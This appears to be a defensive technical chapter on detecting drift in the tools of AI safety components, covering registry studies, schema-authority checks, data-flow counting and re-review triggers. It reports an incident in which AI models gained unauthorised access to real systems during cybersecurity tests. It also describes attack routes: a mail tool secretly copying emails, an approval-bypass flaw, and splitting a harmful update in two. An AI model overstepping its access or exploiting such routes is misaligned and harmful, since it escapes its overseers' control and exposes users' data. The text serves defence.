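Removing a tool can also be slow. In a setup AWS describes for developers' own machines, each client typically checks the registry every 24 hours, so a withdrawn server could keep running for most of a day. An operator who discovers that a tool is hostile needs to block it at the gateway as well as remove it from the registry.

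Version pinning keeps a component running the code that reviewers examined, including any security flaws in it. An operator who pins `get_account_history` at version 1.4 has to watch for fixes and test them quickly, or the pinned version may become more dangerous than an unreviewed update.

### How often do tools change?

*Same Name, Different Server* (Kraishan, 2026) measured changes in the public MCP registry, which is a directory where anyone can publish a server, not an organisation's list of approved tools. In August 2026 it held 21,643 servers, of which 8,900 had published more than one version. About 51% of those 8,900 had changed their description, software packages or network address, and about 41% had made at least one change that left all their identifiers the same, most often by rewriting the description.

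The most worrying group is the 370 servers that kept their name but moved to a different host. Kraishan expects most of these moves were routine, but neither the public registry nor a client that has already installed the server can distinguish a routine move from a takeover. The registry also doesn't store tool definitions, so an operator cannot use it to check whether the text a model reads has changed.

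*Registry Descriptions Go Stale Unevenly* tracked the same kind of data for 89 days and found that three quarters of the entries never changed, while the most active 5% produced three fifths of all changes. This is consistent with Kraishan's result, since the servers that changed in that data make up only about 21% of the whole registry.

*Registry Descriptions Go Stale Unevenly* (2026) estimates that rechecking the 5% of servers with the most past changes would catch only about 27% of the known servers that later changed, and a smaller share once new servers are included. Someone auditing thousands of servers may have to sample this way, but a safety component with three tools can check all three every time it connects.

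### Comparing the live tool with the approved one

A drift check could work as follows.

1. At approval, record the tool's exact description, input schema, version, permissions and network address.
2. Each time the component connects to the tool, fetch the current details and compare them with the record.
3. If they differ, keep using the approved version where possible. Otherwise, stop the tool's risky actions or switch to the fallback.
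4. Send reviewers the difference, along with the risk-profile assumptions listed in the tool's entry.
5. Approve the new version and update the record, or refuse it.

Microsoft says its clients already compare tool descriptions with the approved contract when an agent connects, and that a change to a server's metadata triggers a new review. Its account is inconsistent about whether clients automatically pause risky actions. Microsoft describes this as current practice in one passage, as part of an "ideal state" in another, and as something clients "should" do in a third. Automatically detecting and blocking unknown servers is clearly still a goal. Microsoft's account is therefore good evidence for the comparison in step 2 but uncertain evidence for step 3.

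Comparing descriptions alone can miss an important change. *SchemaCaps* (Ameur, Bouzefrane and Banerjee, 2026) gives the example of Desktop Commander, a server that lets an agent run commands on a computer. In one release, its command tool accepted a command and a time limit. The next release also let the agent choose the shell, the program that interprets the command. Every old request still worked, so a compatibility test would have passed. But a safety rule written for one shell might no longer control what could run.

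Compatibility and authority are different questions. Let $S$ be the set of requests that the old schema accepts and $S'$ the set that the new one accepts. An update is compatible if $S \subseteq S'$, meaning that the tool still accepts every old request. Now let $\pi_K(S)$ be the combinations of values that a request can give to the arguments in $K$, which control things such as the target of an action or the destination of data. The update adds no authority if

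$$\pi_K(S') \subseteq \pi_K(S)$$

The first condition requires the new version to accept at least as much as the old one, and the second requires it to accept no more where authority is concerned. The new Desktop Commander release meets the first condition but fails the second.

Ameur and colleagues applied this test to 604 releases of 39 public MCP servers. Of 580 compatible changes to tools' input schemas, 412 allowed some new value or field, and at least 76 of these added or widened an argument that carries authority. Most of the changes their software flagged as carrying authority came from two packages, so the study shows that such updates happen but not how common they are.

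The team also examined eight programs that connect to MCP servers or scan them. They could determine the behaviour of six, and none of these prompted for new approval when a tool's input schema widened. One scanner compared only descriptions and gave no warning. An operator who relies on such a program to detect changes would need a separate check.

A stricter check leads to more approval requests. The table compares how many each rule would have produced for existing tools in the studied releases, which span 21 months.

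| Rule for asking again | Requests | What the rule accepts without asking |
|---|---|---|
| Any change to the tool's definition | 2,004 | New behaviour behind an unchanged definition |
| Any change to the input schema | 1,197 | New behaviour, and new descriptions |
| Possible new authority in the schema | 645 | New behaviour, new descriptions, and restrictions that make old requests fail |
| Old requests may stop working | 617 | New behaviour, new descriptions, and the 412 compatible widenings |

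The third rule, which Ameur and colleagues propose, is a reasonable compromise for a person who uses many tools. It suits a safety component less well, because new wording in a tool's description can change the component's verdicts. A restriction that makes old requests fail adds no authority, but it could disable a lookup that the component depends on. An operator with only a few tools can realistically check every change to their definitions. The workload also depends on the supplier, since third-party servers produced 605 of the 645 requests under the third rule and official reference servers produced 40.

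### Comparing everything an agent may do

A tool's definition doesn't include the component's credentials, memory, logging or approval rules. In *AgentRiskBOM*, Dutta and Moharir (2026) propose a structured record of all of these that software can compare between versions. They wrote records for 13 open-source agents and introduced 33 changes, including new tools, wider permissions, disabled logging and missing approval steps. Their software detected every change and identified its type.

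Every change in the test was an edit to the record itself, so the perfect score shows only that software can reliably compare two documents, not whether those documents match the running agent. Dutta and Moharir acknowledge that the method depends on accurate declarations. In a survey of the field, *Software Engineering for LLM-Based Agents*, Ge, Feng and colleagues (2026) similarly say that such a comparison helps reviewers, but somebody still has to enforce the decision and check what the agent does when it runs.

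Sometimes reviewers can't compare the two versions exactly, for instance because a supplier describes a new permission vaguely. *Versioned Transitive Dependency-Closure Binding and Operation-Time Effect Governance for Agent Skills* (2026) proposes marking that part of the comparison "unknown" and letting the review fail closed. For a safety component, this should mean refusing the update and keeping the approved version, rather than blocking users' messages until the supplier gives more detail.

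A tool's behaviour can change while its definition stays the same, and a check of the definition would miss this. *ProbeID* (2026) records a tool's answers to a set of requests, then later repeats the requests to see whether the answers have changed. In a simulated attack in which a server turned hostile, this reduced the share of corrupted calls from 6.3% to 1.7%. In a test on seven tools that had really changed, the method rejected only three. Three of the four it accepted had just one recorded request, too few for it to detect any difference.

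The method also works less well for tools whose correct answers change, such as one that reports current conditions. An operator could avoid much of this problem for `get_account_history` by creating test accounts with fixed numbers of violations. The accounts' ages would still increase daily, so the check would have to calculate the expected age. A hostile outside service might also detect the test requests and answer those correctly.

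### Counting flows instead of tools

None of these comparisons measures how a new tool combines with the old ones. Counting the possible data flows can help. A component with $r$ tools that read data and $s$ tools that send it somewhere has $r \times s$ possible flows, because data can flow from any reader to any sender.

| Tool set | Tools | Possible flows |
|---|---|---|
| Five readers and two senders | 7 | 10 |
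| One more reader | 8 | 12 |
| One more sender | 8 | 15 |
| One more tool that reads and sends | 8 | 18 |

Suppose a component has five tools that read data and two that send it, which gives ten possible flows from a reader to a sender. Adding a reader creates two more flows, a 20% increase, and adding a sender creates five more, a 50% increase. Adding a tool that does both creates eight more, an 80% increase, because it can also send the data it reads itself. The number of tools rises by 14% in each case, so a reviewer who only counts tools would underestimate the change, especially when the new tool can send data.

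The first tool that can send data out matters most, because it creates a flow from every tool that reads data. A component with five reading tools and no sending tool has no such flows, and adding one sending tool creates five. A safety component usually reads both untrusted text and private data already, so its first sending tool also completes the "lethal trifecta", the combination of those two with a way to send data out.

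Counting the flows helps to list them but doesn't measure their risk. Sending an account's age to an internal ticket system is far less serious than sending private messages to another company, yet each counts as one flow. The operator could keep the full list in the risk profile and mark each flow as acceptable, blocked by a named control, or in need of review. Marking ten flows takes little time, and a new sender gives the reviewer five specific questions to answer.

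Some dangerous changes don't alter the number of flows. A wider credential lets an existing read tool fetch more private data. If an existing lookup tool starts returning text that outsiders can write, an attacker may be able to direct data through all ten flows. The operator therefore has to recheck the list when a tool's access or sources change, as well as when somebody adds a tool.

### Cases where approval and reality parted

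In 2025, a package called postmark-mcp, which let agents send email through the Postmark service, worked normally for several releases. A later release sent a hidden copy of each email to an outside address. Users who had pinned an earlier version would have kept the harmless code, while those who updated automatically extended their trust in the old code to the new code. Comparing descriptions would have been a poor defence, because the tool could keep the same description and inputs. A list of approved network addresses would probably not have helped either, since the copies went out through the email service the tool was meant to use.

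A flaw in the code editor Cursor, CVE-2025-54136, let someone change the command behind an MCP server after a user had approved the server. Cursor tied the approval to the server's name in the project's settings, not to the command. Someone who could edit a shared project could add a harmless entry, wait for a colleague to approve it, and then replace the command. Cursor would run the new command without asking again. The company fixed the flaw in 2025. An operator can avoid the same mistake by recording a fingerprint of everything an approval covers and requiring new approval when the fingerprint changes.

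Environments can also drift from their descriptions. eSecurity Planet's *Anthropic Tightens Claude Security After Agents Access Live Systems* (2026) reports three incidents in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to real systems during cybersecurity tests. The models were running without their normal cyber safeguards, and a misconfiguration had left a third party's test environment connected to the internet. Anthropic attributed the incidents partly to its own operational security and partly to the models' willingness to take harmful actions for a narrow goal.

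These were tests of models, not changes to a safety component's tools, but a risk profile can contain the same kind of error. If the profile assumes that the component has no internet access, someone can test this by trying to open a connection. Anthropic now requires outside testers to verify isolation before every evaluation. An operator could do the same before each release of a component and also on a schedule, because a network change elsewhere in the company might open a route to the internet.

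Anthropic also added a classifier that watches for models trying to escape a test environment or unexpectedly gaining internet access. It then blocks the tool call, ends the task and alerts a person. Part of the classifier's job is to detect drift in another system's environment, but it is also a safety component, so someone needs to check that its own access matches what was approved.

### What monitoring can catch after good tests

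*Tool-Making and Self-Evolving LLM Agents in Low-Latency Systems* (Kujanpää, Liu and colleagues, 2026) gives the clearest account of a tool that passed its tests and then misled a live system. The paper describes an agent that diagnoses loading-dock alarms at an Amazon warehouse by following a written procedure. A language model turned the procedure's steps into small tools with version numbers, and the team tested each tool on cases with known answers before release. The live system logs the version, inputs and output of every call, and a separate monitoring agent reviews the logs in batches.

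One tool passed its offline tests but returned "true" unusually often in production, and the monitoring agent flagged the high rate. This happened because the procedure required the number of currently active events, while the live data source reported all events so far. In another case, a data source changed from percentages to decimals without notice, so 75 became 0.75. The monitoring agent caught this because the values as a whole had shifted.

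Both problems could occur in a safety component. If `get_account_history` started counting every report against a user instead of only confirmed violations, the classifier would treat people who had been falsely reported more harshly. If an outside service that scores links from 0 to 100 switched to a scale from 0 to 1, a rule that blocks links scoring above 60 would never block anything. A drift check on the tool's description or inputs would miss both changes, because only the meaning of the output had changed.

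Logging the version lets staff connect a change in results with a change in the tool. Kujanpää and colleagues correct a faulty tool by generating a new version, testing it on held-out cases and having a person review it before release. The agent doesn't need retraining, so staff can also return to an older version by changing a setting, though they haven't had to. The tools have handled more than 5,000 alarms in real operation. This is useful evidence, but nobody in a warehouse is trying to fool the alarm system, so it is weak evidence of how the tools would handle deliberate attacks.

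Monitoring is better at finding faults than attacks. Suppose the lookup handles a million calls a day and 2% of them return at least one violation. Chance alone would rarely move that share by more than about 0.03 percentage points in a day, so even a fault that raised it only to 2.2% would stand out, although weekends and new customers would cause further variation. An attacker who clears one account's record changes one result in a million, which would not noticeably move the share. Finding that attack depends on controls over who can edit the record, or on staff who happen to examine the case.

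### What should reopen the whole risk profile?

A re-review trigger is a defined change that sends an approved tool back to reviewers. AWS's triggers are a new version or an expired review, and Microsoft's is a change in the tool's metadata. Both concern a single tool. They don't establish when an organisation should reconsider the risk of the component as a whole. For a safety component, reasonable grounds for doing so would be:

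- a change makes one of the profile's written assumptions false;
- monitoring or an incident reveals a kind of failure that the profile doesn't list;
- another system begins to act on the component's verdicts, for example by suspending accounts automatically;
- the operator replaces the model behind the component;
- small changes together exceed a limit that reviewers set at the last full assessment.

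Small changes are the hardest to handle because each can pass its own review. *Scaling Human-AI Coding Collaboration Requires a Governable Consensus Layer* (2026) gives an invented example in which a team restricts an agent to the permissions its current task needs. Several releases later, a coding assistant working from an outdated copy of the code adds a connector and reuses a convenient function that supplies a credential for the whole workspace. The paper argues that a restriction needs its own version history and checks because the people and agents who later edit the code may not know about it.

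An attacker can also split a harmful change into two updates. Ameur and colleagues describe an update that lets a tool accept any extra field, followed by another that names a specific field, such as a destination for data. The second update looks like a restriction if reviewers compare it only with the previous version. Comparing it with the last fully assessed version would reveal the tool's new authority.

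*Are You Still the Agent I Authorized?* (2026) proposes a fixed ceiling on the authority of agents that change over time. An agent can lose authority freely and regain it only with supporting evidence, but no evidence from its operation can raise the ceiling. A safety component's risk profile could set similar limits. Suppose reviewers accept a component with five readers and two senders, which makes ten flows from readers to senders, and set a ceiling of 15. Each new reader adds only two flows. Two more readers bring the total to 14, and a third brings it to 16, which exceeds the ceiling and reopens the profile.

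Reliability can cross a limit in the same way. In the earlier invented example, a component that fails closed held more harmless conversations than it did without a lookup once lookups failed for about 0.6% of conversations. Suppose each lookup fails independently 0.2% of the time and the component needs all of them. The chance that at least one fails is

$$1 - 0.998^n$$

for $n$ lookups. With three, that is just under 0.6%. The fourth takes it to 0.8%, so the component may now do more harm to ordinary users than it did with no lookups, even though the fourth is as reliable as the first. Someone testing the fourth lookup alone would find nothing unusual.

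Choosing the limits takes judgement, because limits that are too high never apply, and limits that are too low make reviewers reopen the profile so often that they stop paying attention. Ameur and colleagues warn that even their less demanding rule would invite people to approve requests without reading them. A full reassessment on a fixed date, perhaps once a year, would catch changes that the limits don't cover, such as a gradual shift in who uses the product.

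The operator also has to decide what the component does while reviewers reassess it. Switching it off would remove the protection it provides. Returning to the last fully assessed tool set is usually safer if staff have tested it recently. But if abusers have since found a way around that older version, it may be better to keep the newest tool temporarily, with a narrower credential and closer human supervision.
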